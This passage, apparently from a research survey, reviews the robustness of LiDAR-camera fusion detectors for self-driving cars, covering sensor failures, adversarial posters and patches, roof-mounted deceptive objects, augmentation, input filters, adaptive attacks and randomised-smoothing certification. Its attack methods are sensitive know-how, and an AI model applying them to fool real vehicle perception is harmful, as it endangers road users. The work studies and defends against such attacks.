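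For the physical tests, Wang and colleagues trained a detector for their own front camera and designed a poster to fool it, which they printed on banner fabric. The detector reported a false object in 49.4% of 344 tests in sunlight, 28.3% of 276 in shade and 19.5% of 292 indoors. Wrinkles and partial covering reduced the rate only to 40.2% and 43.8%. Changes in light weakened the attack more than damage to the poster did, probably because the pattern is so close to the colour of the road that small colour errors can spoil it. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the detector found false objects in the same places without the poster.

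These rates do not measure how often a moving car would brake. Wang and colleagues note that driving software is likely to discard an object that appears in only one or two frames. At 50 km/h, a car crosses the 3 m between the nearest and farthest test positions in about a fifth of a second. On KITTI images, the attack worked best at 9 to 10 m and weakened farther away, where the poster covers fewer pixels. A slow car would detect the false object for longer, but would also have more time to recover from the mistake. Wang and colleagues did not test at night or in rain, and expect the posters to work poorly in those conditions.

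## Whether combining LiDAR and cameras makes detection robust

A poster on the road can make a camera-only detector report a car, but a LiDAR would measure flat ground in the same place. The case for fusion detectors rests on examples like this, in which one sensor makes up for the other's failure. The argument has three premises:

1. The two sensors fail separately.
2. The sensor that still works carries enough information to find the objects.
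3. The detector relies on that sensor when the other one fails.

If all three hold, the benefit is large. For example, if the camera misses 40% of objects, the LiDAR misses 30%, and the misses are independent, both sensors miss only 12% of objects (0.4 × 0.3).

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2022) propose in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* that when one sensor fails, a fusion detector should do no worse than a detector built for the remaining sensor alone. If it does worse, they argue, developers should run two separate detectors and merge the resulting bounding boxes.

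### Do the two sensors miss the same objects?

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran StreamPETR, a camera-only detector, and TransFusion-L, a LiDAR-only version of TransFusion, on the nuScenes validation data. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether each detector found it. The table shows the percentage of objects missed. The last column multiplies the two detectors' miss rates to give the percentage both would miss if their misses were independent.

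| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6 | 39.8 | 31.2 | 21.3 |
| 0–10 m | 18.7 | 15.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 13.2 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1 | 42.9 | 35.2 | 26.6 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1 | 62.1 | 58.3 | 47.9 |

The detectors miss the same objects more often than they would by chance, at every distance and within each class. For example, they miss the same 23% of cars, but if their misses were independent, they would both miss 12%. Occlusion is a likely cause, since a van can hide a pedestrian from all of the self-driving car's sensors.

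Because the two detectors miss many of the same objects, adding the second sensor brings only about half the benefit it would if their misses were independent. The LiDAR detector alone finds 60.2% of objects. Counting objects found by either detector raises the total to 68.8%, compared with 78.7% if the misses were independent. A fusion detector might do better than this count suggests, because it can combine two weak signals that neither detector would report alone.

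Cameras help with small objects. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. All these figures measure ordinary misses on clean recordings, not what happens when a sensor breaks.

### When weather affects both sensors

KITTI-C allows a fairly direct comparison of a detector with and without images. EPNet adds image features to LiDAR points and otherwise resembles the LiDAR-only PointRCNN, as Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, point out. These are the AP scores for cars from Dong and colleagues:

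| Detector | Clean | Crosstalk | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN (LiDAR) | 80.57 | 71.53 | 50.36 | 51.27 | 72.14 |
| EPNet (LiDAR and camera) | 82.72 | 82.10 | 34.58 | 36.27 | 44.35 |

Crosstalk affects only the LiDAR, and the images almost eliminate the damage, probably because they help EPNet reject stray points. Fog, rain and snow also affect the images, and EPNet does much worse than PointRCNN in these conditions. The rain and snow simulator probably exaggerates the losses for cars on KITTI, but it changes the points for both detectors, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

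Dong and colleagues also added noise to both sensors at once for Focals Conv, another fusion detector. Its accuracy fell below that of LiDAR-only detectors, which camera noise cannot affect.

The nuScenes-C results are more favourable to fusion. On the 21 corruptions that apply to LiDAR detectors, the three fusion detectors lose between 11.6% and 12.7% of their mAP, compared with 16.0% for the LiDAR-only CenterPoint. But CenterPoint is a weaker LiDAR detector than those inside the fusion models, so the images may not explain the whole difference. In simulated snow, the camera-only BEVFormer's mAP falls to almost zero, and the fusion detector FUTR3D scores 52.73, less than CenterPoint's 55.90.

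The two benchmarks cannot show whether the dataset or the detector design causes this difference, because both fusion detectors tested on KITTI-C add image features to individual points and none of those tested on nuScenes-C do.

### When the sensors disagree about where things are

Calibration errors can harm detection far more than image noise. On KITTI-C, they reduce EPNet's score from 82.72 to 35.14 and Focals Conv's from 85.88 to 43.01. Noise in the camera image lowers EPNet's score by at most about 2 points.

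Point-level fusion is so sensitive because a small rotation error can match LiDAR points to the wrong part of the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of 1° shifts each point by about 17 pixels. The rear of a car 1.6 m wide and 30 m away is 53 pixels wide, so about a third of its points pick up image features from whatever is beside the car. At 60 m, about two thirds do.

On nuScenes-C, the same kind of calibration error barely lowers mAP. TransFusion drops from 66.38 to 66.22 and BEVFusion from 68.45 to 68.39. BEVFusion loses over 5% of its mAP when the images are noisy, and badly misaligned images should be no more useful than noisy ones, so the simulated calibration errors are probably too small to be a serious test.

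Other tests of TransFusion seem to contradict each other. When Yu and colleagues rotated each camera's calibration by up to 5°, TransFusion's mAP fell only from 66.9 to 66.5. *MultiCorrupt* used rotations of at most 3° on at most 60% of the data, but TransFusion lost 31% of its NDS.

The likely reason is that *MultiCorrupt* disturbs the LiDAR data, since its analysis lists spatial misalignment among the point cloud perturbations. A 3° rotation shifts a point at 30 m range by 1.6 m, which would misplace a box even in a detector without cameras. Running a LiDAR-only detector on the same data would show how much of the loss is due to fusion.

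LiDAR timing errors also harm detection more than camera timing errors do. TransFusion scored 65.9 when Yu and colleagues froze half of the camera frames, but 33.4 when they froze half of the LiDAR frames.

### How much can one sensor do alone?

On clean data, LiDAR alone performs almost as well as LiDAR and cameras combined. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) reports 65.1 mAP on the nuScenes validation data for TransFusion-L, which uses only LiDAR, and 67.5 for the full TransFusion. Losing the cameras should therefore lower the score by only a few points.

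Camera-only detectors are further behind, but the gap has narrowed. DETR3D scored 34.9 in Yu and colleagues' tests, while the newer StreamPETR scored 55.0 in Cao and colleagues' tests. A fusion detector that loses its LiDAR in daylight should therefore still find many objects, but at night or in snow the cameras alone may not be good enough.

### What happens when the LiDAR fails

Yu and colleagues tested whether fusion detectors make use of the intact sensor. In one test, each object had a 50% chance of losing all its LiDAR points while remaining visible to the cameras, as can happen with a black car in the rain. In others, they narrowed the LiDAR's view to 120 degrees or removed all its points. They also switched off every camera except the front one. The scores are nuScenes mAP in per cent:

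| Detector | Clean | Half the objects without points | 120° LiDAR view | No LiDAR | Front camera only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (LiDAR) | 56.8 | 28.4 | 15.6 | 0 | – |
| DETR3D (cameras) | 34.9 | – | – | – | 3.3 |
| PointAugmenting (both) | 46.9 | 21.3 | 13.3 | 0 | 31.6 |
| MVX-Net (both) | 61.0 | 34.0 | 17.6 | 0 | 17.5 |
| TransFusion (both) | 66.9 | 34.6 | 20.3 | 0 | 64.4 |

None of the fusion detectors finds any objects without LiDAR points, although the camera-only DETR3D scores 34.9 with six cameras. When half the objects lose their points, TransFusion keeps 52% of its score and the LiDAR-only CenterPoint keeps 50%, so the cameras recover almost none of the missing objects.

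Yu and colleagues write that every fusion detector was more robust than the single-sensor ones, but their scores for LiDAR faults don't support this. PointAugmenting, a fusion detector, scores below the LiDAR-only CenterPoint when objects lose their points or the LiDAR's field of view narrows, though its score on clean data is also lower. Both score zero without LiDAR.

MVX-Net also fails when it loses camera input. With five of its six cameras off, its score falls from 61.0 to 17.5, far below that of a LiDAR-only detector. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* found the more common pattern, in which a clean LiDAR makes up for obstructed cameras but not the reverse.

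### Why designs rely on different sensors

Dong and colleagues found that fusion detectors which cope well with damaged images tend to cope badly with a damaged point cloud. The table shows mAP on nuScenes-C when the LiDAR is faulty, and the average share of mAP lost under three kinds of image noise:

| Detector | Clean | Faulty motion compensation | Lost LiDAR view | Loss from image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
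| FUTR3D | 64.17 | 31.87 | 26.32 | 12.9% |
| BEVFusion | 68.45 | 27.57 | 27.17 | 5.3% |
| TransFusion | 66.38 | 9.01 | 24.63 | 2.5% |

A detector's robustness depends largely on how it combines LiDAR and camera data. In point-level fusion, the detector looks up image features at the pixel where each LiDAR point lands. An object with no LiDAR points therefore gets no image features, and the detector misses it even when it is clear in the image.

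TransFusion fuses at the level of proposals, picking candidate objects from the LiDAR data and then refining them with image features. It has no candidates if the points are missing, and the candidates start in the wrong places if faulty motion compensation has moved the points. Noisy images do little harm because they only affect the refinement.

FUTR3D also works with candidate objects, but it gathers features from both sensors for each one and does not need the LiDAR to propose them. That probably explains why its score is more than three times TransFusion's when the LiDAR points are in the wrong place, and why its score drops more than TransFusion's when the images are noisy.

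BEVFusion joins a bird's-eye-view grid from each sensor. The camera grid contains features even where the LiDAR grid is empty, so in principle the detector could use them. But the layers that process the joined grid were trained only on scenes in which both halves were full, so they did not learn to work with one.

None of the three fusion detectors meets Yu and colleagues' standard when the LiDAR fails. The two LiDAR faults in the table don't affect the cameras, and BEVFormer, using only clean camera images, scores 41.65, higher than any of the fusion detectors under these faults.

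### Five detectors on *MultiCorrupt*

*MultiCorrupt* compares five fusion detectors under ten corruptions at three severities. It also links the two sensors more carefully than nuScenes-C does, by deriving the fog in the images from the settings of the LiDAR fog. These are the percentages of clean NDS that each detector keeps:

| Detector | Fewer LiDAR beams | Fog | Snow | Missing cameras | Darkness | All ten |
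|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 79 | 81 | 83 | 97 | 95 | 86.5 |
| SparseFusion | 69 | 77 | 77 | 95 | 96 | 83.4 |
| BEVFusion | 68 | 75 | 77 | 97 | 97 | 83.0 |
| TransFusion | 63 | 75 | 75 | 99 | 99 | 82.4 |
| DeepInteraction | 66 | 58 | 76 | 84 | 93 | 79.5 |

TransFusion again does best when the cameras fail and worst when the LiDAR fails. DeepInteraction exchanges information between the sensors early and repeatedly, so errors from either one can spread to the other. SparseFusion runs separate detection branches for each sensor and combines them late.

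CMT keeps the features from each sensor as separate tokens that the detector can use independently. Its developers also trained it with one sensor randomly missing. Because CMT differs from the others in both design and training, its lead could come from either or both, and *MultiCorrupt* calls for further study of the training method. The benchmark includes no single-sensor detectors, so it ranks fusion designs without testing whether fusion improves robustness.

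### Attacks through the camera alone

An attacker can choose which sensor to target, so a second sensor helps only if the detector can resist false information from the attacked one. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) made white-box attacks on six fusion detectors by changing only the images.

They first looked for the parts of an image where changes do the most harm. For each scene, they optimised both a pattern and a mask M that controls how strongly the pattern covers each part of the image, by minimising

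L_adv + λ × L_mask

L_adv is small when the detector's confidence in the objects is low, L_mask is small when the mask covers little, and λ sets the balance between them. The mask therefore stays strong only where it helps the attacker. These areas were mainly on the objects for four detectors, including TransFusion and DeepInteraction, but were spread across the scene for two detectors from different research groups, both called BEVFusion.

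The location of the weak areas determined which patches worked. A patch on the road reduced one BEVFusion model's mAP from 0.824 to 0.353 and the other's from 0.886 to 0.553, hiding objects that the patch did not touch. It had almost no effect on the other four models. The attack assumed a stationary car and a patch designed for that scene.

A camera grid covering the whole road may leave room for harmful features from such a patch, as Zhu and colleagues suggested for camera-only detectors. But UVTR, one of the four unaffected detectors, also puts both sensors' features into a shared 3D grid, so a shared grid alone does not explain the weakness.

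Patches on the object itself worked against all six detectors. The average confidence in the target fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while detection of other objects hardly changed. TransFusion had the largest drop, from 0.655 to 0.070, although it lost only 2.5 points of mAP when Yu and colleagues switched off five of its cameras. Its good results with missing or noisy images show that it can work without the cameras, but its output still depends on them when an attacker supplies a misleading image.

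The physical evidence is limited. Cheng and colleagues photographed pedestrians with and without a patch, then replaced the front-camera images in 30 nuScenes frames with these photographs and kept the original LiDAR data. The patch lowered average confidence from 0.672 to 0.217. The substitution is reasonable because a flat patch would change the LiDAR data very little, but the test covers only three pedestrians, and the camera and LiDAR never recorded the same scene.

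### One object that deceives both sensors

Abdelfattah and colleagues designed an object to go on the roof of a car, optimising its shape to mislead the LiDAR and its colours to mislead the camera. They started with a sphere of 40 cm radius and trained one object per detector on all the KITTI training scenes. They then used a simulator to add each object to the LiDAR scans and images of the validation scenes.

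They attacked EPNet and Frustum-PointNet, which uses the sensors in sequence. In Frustum-PointNet, an image detector draws a 2D box around each car, and a second network looks for the car only among the LiDAR points inside that box. The table gives the share of previously detected cars that the detectors missed:

| Object on the roof | Frustum-PointNet | EPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24.39% | 5.45% |
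| LiDAR attack only | 34.24% | 5.91% |
| Image attack only | 42.8% | 48.64% |
| Both | 55.60% | 63.19% |

For Frustum-PointNet, the often-quoted result that the object hides more than half of all cars is somewhat overstated. A plain sphere accounts for 24 of the 56 percentage points. Frustum-PointNet also often still reported a car but drew its box badly, which counts as a miss if the overlap with the true box is 0.7 or less. For EPNet, almost all of the effect comes from the attack.

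Using camera images as well as LiDAR seems to protect EPNet against deceptive shapes, but it also exposes EPNet to deceptive textures. An optimised shape alone does hardly more harm than a plain sphere, whereas a similar attack on the LiDAR-only PointRCNN succeeded 32.3% of the time, though the two studies used different objects. A deceptive texture defeats EPNet about half the time, while PointRCNN is not exposed to this attack because it uses no camera images. Combining shape and texture raises the attack's success rate on EPNet by another 15 points, so the shape becomes useful to the attacker once the image is unreliable.

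Nobody in the study built a physical version of the object. The colours the camera sees might change with printing, sunlight and distance. The simulation also placed every object in full view on the roof.

### Training with a sensor missing

The simplest remedy is to remove one sensor's data from some training examples. If the developer does this with probability p, training minimises roughly

(1 − p) × L(both sensors) + p × L(one sensor)

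where L is the detection loss. A larger p gives more weight to sensor failures and less to normal driving.

*MambaFusion* (2026) used this method with a probability of 0.15. It keeps 85.2% of its mAP and 87.9% of its NDS without cameras, and 67.3% of its mAP and 79.7% of its NDS without LiDAR. The older detectors in Yu and colleagues' tests kept none of their mAP without LiDAR. *MambaFusion*'s results are good evidence that a fusion detector can learn to work with either sensor alone.

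It may still fall short of Yu and colleagues' standard. If a detector with those percentages scored 70 mAP on clean data, it would score 47 without LiDAR, below the 55.0 of the camera-only StreamPETR, and 60 without cameras, below the 65.1 of the LiDAR-only TransFusion-L.

Training cannot make up for a design that is unable to use one sensor when the other fails. MVX-Net adds image features to the LiDAR data, so it cannot use the images when the points are missing. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on a mixture of clean and faulty data, its average under camera faults rose from 44.3 to 49.1, but its average under LiDAR faults fell from 26.4 to 24.6 and its clean mAP fell from 61.0 to 59.4.

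### Designs built for sensor failure

Some newer designs can detect objects from each sensor separately. SARFusion has a camera branch, a LiDAR branch and a fusion branch. For each candidate object, a small network estimates which branch is most reliable, using the features near the object and a description of the whole scene learned from captions about weather and time of day. The camera branch can then handle a distant pedestrian with few LiDAR points while the LiDAR branch handles a nearby car.

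SARFusion scores 71.1 mAP on the clean nuScenes validation data, compared with 70.3 for CMT and 68.5 for BEVFusion, so the extra branches do not appear to reduce accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report that it also beats the other detectors they tested in simulated snow, rain, fog and sunlight. Part of that lead may be because they trained the selection network on artificially degraded sensor data, while most of the older detectors were trained without such data.

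Detectors that combine LiDAR and cameras usually depend on LiDAR, but *LiteFusion* (2025) starts with a camera detector and uses the LiDAR points only as extra geometric information. Adding the LiDAR data raises mAP by 20.4 points. If the LiDAR fails, the camera detector can still run, but the car would probably lose about as much accuracy as the LiDAR had added.

Other work adds a module to an existing detector to avoid retraining everything. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) places a small network after the sensors' features have merged, to correct unusual values before the detection head reads them. It reports gains of 4.4% mAP in low light and 1.2% when cameras drop out. These gains are modest, and the network can only use information that survived the merging. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) instead changes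 the fusion step so that it can handle a missing or corrupted sensor, and reports large improvements over earlier shared-grid methods on the *MultiCorrupt* data.

Cao and colleagues used their record of missed objects to map how reliable each sensor is at every position around the car. Adding this map raised clean mAP by 1.3 points for TransFusion and 1.1 for BEVFusion, but only 0.1 for GAFusion, which already adapts its use of the sensors. Engineers can inspect such a map before a car goes on the road, unlike the weights inside a fusion network. But the map comes from recordings made with working sensors, and its only live measurement is the density of LiDAR points, so it would not reflect a blinded camera or points misplaced by a motion error.

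These designs mostly address sensors that are missing or visibly degraded. An adversarial patch is harder to recognise because the camera is working and the rest of the image looks normal. Cheng and colleagues attacked six detectors, but not CMT, the strongest detector on *MultiCorrupt*. Repeating their attack on CMT and SARFusion would show whether training a detector to work without a camera also helps it disregard camera input that an attacker has manipulated.

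## Defences: augmentation, input filtering and certified bounds

Every defence depends on an assumption about how the input will change. Augmentation, or training on altered copies of the data, assumes that changes on the road will resemble those alterations. Input filtering assumes that a simple operation on the scan can remove a perturbation or disrupt its effect. Certification proves a limit on the damage that any change in a defined set can do, but the proof does not cover changes outside that set.

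### Training on simulated weather

Recordings of bad weather are too scarce to supply most of a detector's training data. Li and colleagues point out that Boreas covers only four rainy and five snowy scenes. A simulator can produce more data by changing the points in a clear scan without moving the cars, so the boxes drawn for that scan are still correct. By training on Hahner and colleagues' simulated fog, a detector can learn that a distant car may return only a few faint points, and that a cloud of points close to the sensor may not be an object.

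Detectors trained this way did better in real fog, and those trained on simulated snowfall did better in real snow. These are the most convincing results for augmentation because the test data did not come from the simulator. A better score on KITTI-C alone would be weaker evidence, because LISA probably deletes the zero-intensity points on KITTI's cars in simulated rain. A detector trained with LISA could therefore score better on KITTI-C just by learning to recognise cars without those points.

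Simulation helped cameras less at night in Xie and colleagues' tests of FCOS3D. The fog and snow methods model what happens to each laser pulse, whereas the camera corruptions were general image effects that probably miss much of what changes after dark.

### Why general augmentation helps so little

Dong and colleagues found that several general augmentation strategies improved robustness only a little, and they call the problem open. This finding is consistent with the fog and snow results, because those methods trained the detector on the same kind of change it was later tested on.

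Li and colleagues' results show the difference more clearly. They tested part-aware augmentation, which divides each training object into parts and alters the parts at random. It can delete a part's points, thin them out, add noise, or swap in points from another object. They also tested outlier removal, a filter that deletes isolated points before detection. The table shows how many points of AP the eight detectors lost on cars, on average:

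| Corruption | No defence | Part-aware augmentation | Outlier removal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 26.45 | 27.51 | 32.03 | 32.79 |
| Snow | 45.64 | 45.68 | 47.76 | 47.83 |
| Fog | 1.88 | 2.00 | 5.18 | 5.09 |
| Gaussian noise on objects | 12.42 | 11.46 | 14.99 | 14.05 |
| Extra points on parts of objects | 12.81 | 11.80 | 15.01 | 14.14 |
| Stray points across the scene | 3.25 | 3.08 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
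| Points removed at random | 0.73 | 0.77 | 3.45 | 3.39 |
| Mean of all 25 | 11.01 | 10.85 | 13.60 | 13.38 |

Augmentation reduces the loss by about one point for noise and for extra points on objects, both of which resemble the alterations it makes to the training data. It has no effect on the loss in snow and slightly increases it in rain. Averaged over all 25 corruptions, it reduces the loss by only 0.16 points.

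The gain also varied between detectors. VoTr-SSD, the single-stage version of VoTr, gained 2.46 points and PointRCNN gained 1.16, but PV-RCNN, CenterPoint and SE-SSD did not improve. The average gain is so small that these three must have become less robust. An augmentation that works for one detector therefore needs testing on others.

### Does augmentation stop an attacker?

Zhang and colleagues tested the same part-aware method, under the name PA-AUG, and found that it helped little against their attacks, although it helps slightly against natural noise. This is probably because random alterations almost never resemble the attack. A scan of 20,000 points has 60,000 coordinates, and an attacker chooses the combination of shifts that does the most harm. Training on random shifts exposes the detector to typical combinations, whose effects mostly cancel out.

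Random augmentation worked against objects on car roofs, probably because Tu and colleagues' random shapes made up for the lack of roof loads in PIXOR's training data. An attacker who can only add a roof object also has far fewer options than one who can move every point in the scan, so random shapes can cover a much larger share of them.

Random augmentation can protect against an attacker when the weakness comes from a gap in the training data that the random examples fill. The usual defence against shifts of individual points is adversarial training, which uses harmful changes found by an attack instead of random ones.

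### Removing suspicious points

Outlier removal made Li and colleagues' detectors worse on cars under almost every corruption. The filter groups neighbouring points into clusters of 50 and deletes any point whose distance is more than three standard deviations from the typical distance for its cluster. This method is suited to removing stray points, and the loss from stray points across the scene did fall from 3.25 to 2.36.

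The filter lowers detection accuracy even when the scan has hardly changed. Removing points at random lowers the detectors' AP by only 0.73 points without the filter but by 3.45 with it. Slightly rotating the objects lowers it by 0.52 points without the filter and 3.19 with it. The filter itself must therefore lower AP by about 2.7 points on a nearly clean scan. It increases the AP loss by a similar amount on average over all 25 corruptions, so for most of them it neither repairs the damage nor adds much to it beyond its own effect.

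Rain is an exception. The filter added 5.6 points to the loss there, probably because simulated rain had already removed many of the points on cars, leaving the others isolated enough for the filter to delete. Real cars far from the sensor have the same problem. For pedestrians, the filter helped slightly, reducing the loss by 0.14 points on its own and by 1.19 points with augmentation.

An attacker can avoid this kind of filter by adding points close to real surfaces, as LiDAttack does, because points there do not look isolated. A filter that only deletes points also cannot restore the points missing from a scan after a removal attack.

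### Rotating the scan

Instead of looking for bad points, a defence can change the whole scan in the hope that a finely tuned perturbation stops working. Zhang and colleagues tested several such changes:

- flipping the scan, rotating it by 22.5 degrees or enlarging it by 2.5%
- adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm
- rounding every coordinate to the nearest centimetre
- keeping a random 95% of the points

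After a flip, rotation or enlargement, the software reverses the change on the resulting boxes so that they fit the original scene.

Some input filters change the scan too little to undo an attack. Rounding moves a point by less than 1 cm, so it leaves a 10 cm shift almost unchanged. If an attacker adds 164 points, randomly dropping 5% of the scan removes about eight of them.

Rotation is a much larger change, and at first it seems to work. An attack that moves points by up to 10 cm leaves PointPillars with 7.28% of its clean mAP. Rotating the attacked scan before detection raises this to 59.52%. The attacker tuned every shift to the points' original offsets from the pillar centres, which are the features that make PointPillars so vulnerable. Rotation changes these offsets and puts the points into different pillars.

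The attacker can simply include the rotation when designing the perturbation, and the ratio then falls to 7.66%. Geometry explains why almost nothing remains of the defence. If R is the rotation, X the original scan and δ the attacker's shifts, the detector receives

R(X + δ) = RX + Rδ

Rotation does not change lengths, so each shift in Rδ is as long as the corresponding shift in δ, and the attacker can still move every point by up to 10 cm in any direction. The task is the same as attacking an undefended PointPillars in a street that lies at a different angle.

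Flipping the scan has the same weakness. Enlarging it by 2.5% even helps the attacker slightly, since a 10 cm shift becomes 10.25 cm. Fixed changes like these offer almost no protection against an attacker who knows about them, and Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their tests.

### What an adaptive attack has to do

The second rotation test is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. A defender might respond by rotating each scan by a new random angle. The attacker then knows the range of angles but not the next one, so a perturbation tuned to 10 degrees may fail at 25.

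The attacker's answer is to look for shifts that do harm at many angles. At each step, the attacker draws K random transformations T₁ to T_K, calculates the gradient through each and follows the average:

g = (1/K) × Σ_k ∇L(T_k(X_a), G)

As in the earlier attacks, X_a is the altered scan, G is the set of true boxes and L is the detection loss. Gradients that help at only one angle tend to cancel, while those that help at most angles add up. With K = 20, each step takes about 20 times as much computation. Cao and colleagues used the same idea to make an object work from many viewpoints.

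Randomness can still help a little, because one perturbation has to work across many random draws. But a test will exaggerate the benefit if the attacker ignores the randomness or uses a single draw. A defence that rounds coordinates requires a different change to the attack, because the exact gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. The attacker can round the coordinates when running the detector but calculate the gradient as if rounding left them unchanged.

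Small voxels disrupted the white-box attack on SECOND much as a deliberate filter might, but perturbations made on other detectors still worked. Tests of a filter should therefore include both transferred perturbations and attacks that use the defended detector's own gradients.

Few of the recent defences covered here have been tested against adaptive attacks, and the results published in 2025 were not encouraging. Sato and colleagues' adaptive laser attack largely overcame pulse fingerprinting on two LiDARs that had resisted the non-adaptive version. Wang and colleagues' test of retrained camera detectors was partly adaptive, since their generator could produce new posters, and some of these still worked. The gains reported in 2026 for SARFusion and MambaFusion come from tests with missing or degraded sensors, so they are little evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows how these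 detectors choose between sensors.

### Randomised smoothing

Even a careful adaptive test can miss a stronger attack. Certification avoids this by proving a bound that holds for every attack within a defined set. Randomised smoothing is the most practical certification method for large networks, and it requires access only to the network's outputs.

For a network that labels an object, the method works as follows:

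1. Make many copies of the input and add different Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
2. Run the network on every copy and count the labels.
3. Use the most common label as the output.
4. Calculate how far an attacker could change the original input before another label might win.

The last step is possible because Gaussian noise spreads each input over a wide region. If an attacker moves the input slightly, the old and new regions still largely overlap, so the count cannot change abruptly. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the label "car" and the attacker changes the input by a distance d, the share is still at least

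Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose 90% of the copies get the label "car" and σ is 0.25 m. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, a change of 0.25 m leaves at least Φ(0.28), or 61%, of the votes for "car". "Car" keeps its majority up to a change of 1.28 × 0.25, or 0.32 m.

That distance limits the combined shift of all points in the scan, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squared shifts. A limit of 0.32 m would allow an attacker to move one point by 32 cm, 1,000 points by 1 cm each, or 20,000 points by 2.3 mm each. The attack that disabled PointPillars could move every point by 10 cm, which is far outside the guarantee. More noise would raise the limit, but the network would also have to recognise cars through that noise.

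### Why a box needs a median

A detector can combine the boxes from the noisy copies by taking the median of each coordinate. A majority vote does not work, because no two copies are likely to give exactly the same coordinates. The median is also safer than the average, which a few badly misplaced boxes can shift a long way. To move the median past a given value, an attacker has to push half of the outputs past it, and the argument above limits how many can cross.

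For any coordinate of the box, the median after a change of distance d must lie between two percentiles of the outputs before the change:

Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ)

If d is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the 31st percentile of a car's estimated distance is 19.75 m and the 69th is 20.25 m, no change within the budget can move the median outside that range.

A detector also outputs a variable number of boxes, so the boxes from different noisy copies need matching before a median can be computed. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid this matching by certifying only the vehicle directly ahead, using the highest-confidence box. They describe their method as the first certified defence for fusion detectors.

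The method gives a range for each of the seven numbers that define the box (three for position, three for size and one for heading). The final step turns these ranges into a lower limit on the overlap with the true box:

IoU ≥ V_a / (V_true + V_max − V_b)

V_true is the volume of the true box, and V_max is the volume of the largest possible predicted box. V_a and V_b are lower bounds on how much the smallest and largest possible predicted boxes, respectively, overlap the true box.

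The limit is safe but lower than it needs to be. Suppose a predicted car box has the right size and heading, and its centre is certain to be within 25 cm of the true centre, both lengthwise and sideways. For a car 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide, the worst possible IoU is 0.65. The formula guarantees only 0.35, because it subtracts all the area around the true box that any possible box could reach, although no single box reaches all of it.

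### What *COMMIT* certifies

Huang and colleagues certify robustness to changes in the angle or distance of the vehicle ahead, rather than to small shifts of individual points. The vehicle may turn by up to 30 degrees either way, or stand anywhere between 10 and 15 m away. Both changes alter the image and the LiDAR scan together, and move many pixels and points far beyond the noise budget.

The solution is to divide the range into small steps. For rotation, they use 600 intervals of 0.1 degrees. They place the vehicle at one end of each interval, run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies and calculate how much the input can change before the next interval begins. For two sensors, d/σ becomes

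√( M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p² )

where M_x and M_p are the largest changes in the image and the point cloud within an interval, and σ_x and σ_p are the noise levels. This allows each sensor to have a different amount of noise. The lowest limit over all 600 intervals then holds for the whole range of angles.

They tested four detectors on 62 scenes for each kind of change, all made in the CARLA simulator. MonoCon uses only the camera and SECOND only the LiDAR. The fusion detector CLOCs combines candidate boxes from separate image and LiDAR detectors, while Focals Conv adds image features to the LiDAR data. All four found every vehicle on clean data. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of scenes with a certificate, and the second is the percentage in which the smoothed detector withstood a search through thousands of angles or distances:

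| Detector | Rotation: confidence above 0.8 | Rotation: IoU above 0.5 | Distance: confidence above 0.8 | Distance: IoU above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 76 / 81 | 0 / 3 | 27 / 27 | 0 / 2 |
| SECOND | 0 / 0 | 0 / 55 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 81 |
| CLOCs | 50 / 50 | 53 / 98 | 61 / 84 | 48 / 81 |
| Focals Conv | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 8 |

The certificate gives a lower bound on the worst-case score, and the search gives an upper bound. For confidence under rotation, the two bounds are nearly equal. For IoU, they are often far apart, partly because the overlap formula is very conservative. No detector is certified for an IoU of 0.8 under either change, even over the smallest ranges tested.

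Huang and colleagues conclude that fusion detectors are more robust than single-sensor ones. The results for CLOCs support this for box accuracy, but Focals Conv has no certificate for the box over either full range. For confidence, the result depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the camera-only MonoCon has a certificate in 92% of the rotation scenes, compared with 68% for CLOCs. The figures for SECOND also need care, because one table gives it a certificate for an IoU above 0.5 in all 62 scenes when the vehicle turns by up to 10 degrees, but another gives it none in 15 of those scenes.

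Smoothing also changes the detector's confidence. When the vehicle could turn by up to 20 degrees, confidence stayed above 0.8 in every scene for the ordinary CLOCs, but in only half for the smoothed version. At 30 degrees, the share fell to 3% for the ordinary version and remained at half for the smoothed one. Doubling the noise raised CLOCs's certified share at 30 degrees from 50% to 79% but lowered MonoCon's from 76% to 31%, so no single noise level suits both detectors.

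### The cost and reach of a certificate

Certifying one scene against rotation takes 600,000 runs of the detector (600 × 1,000). At 20 scans a second, the speed reported for SECOND, this would take more than eight hours on one processor, and all 62 scenes would take about three weeks. Huang and colleagues note that certification is done before deployment, and they describe smoothed detection as efficient. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector, so the car must process many noisy copies of every scan. With 100 copies, one scan would take five seconds at the same speed unless the computer ran them in parallel.

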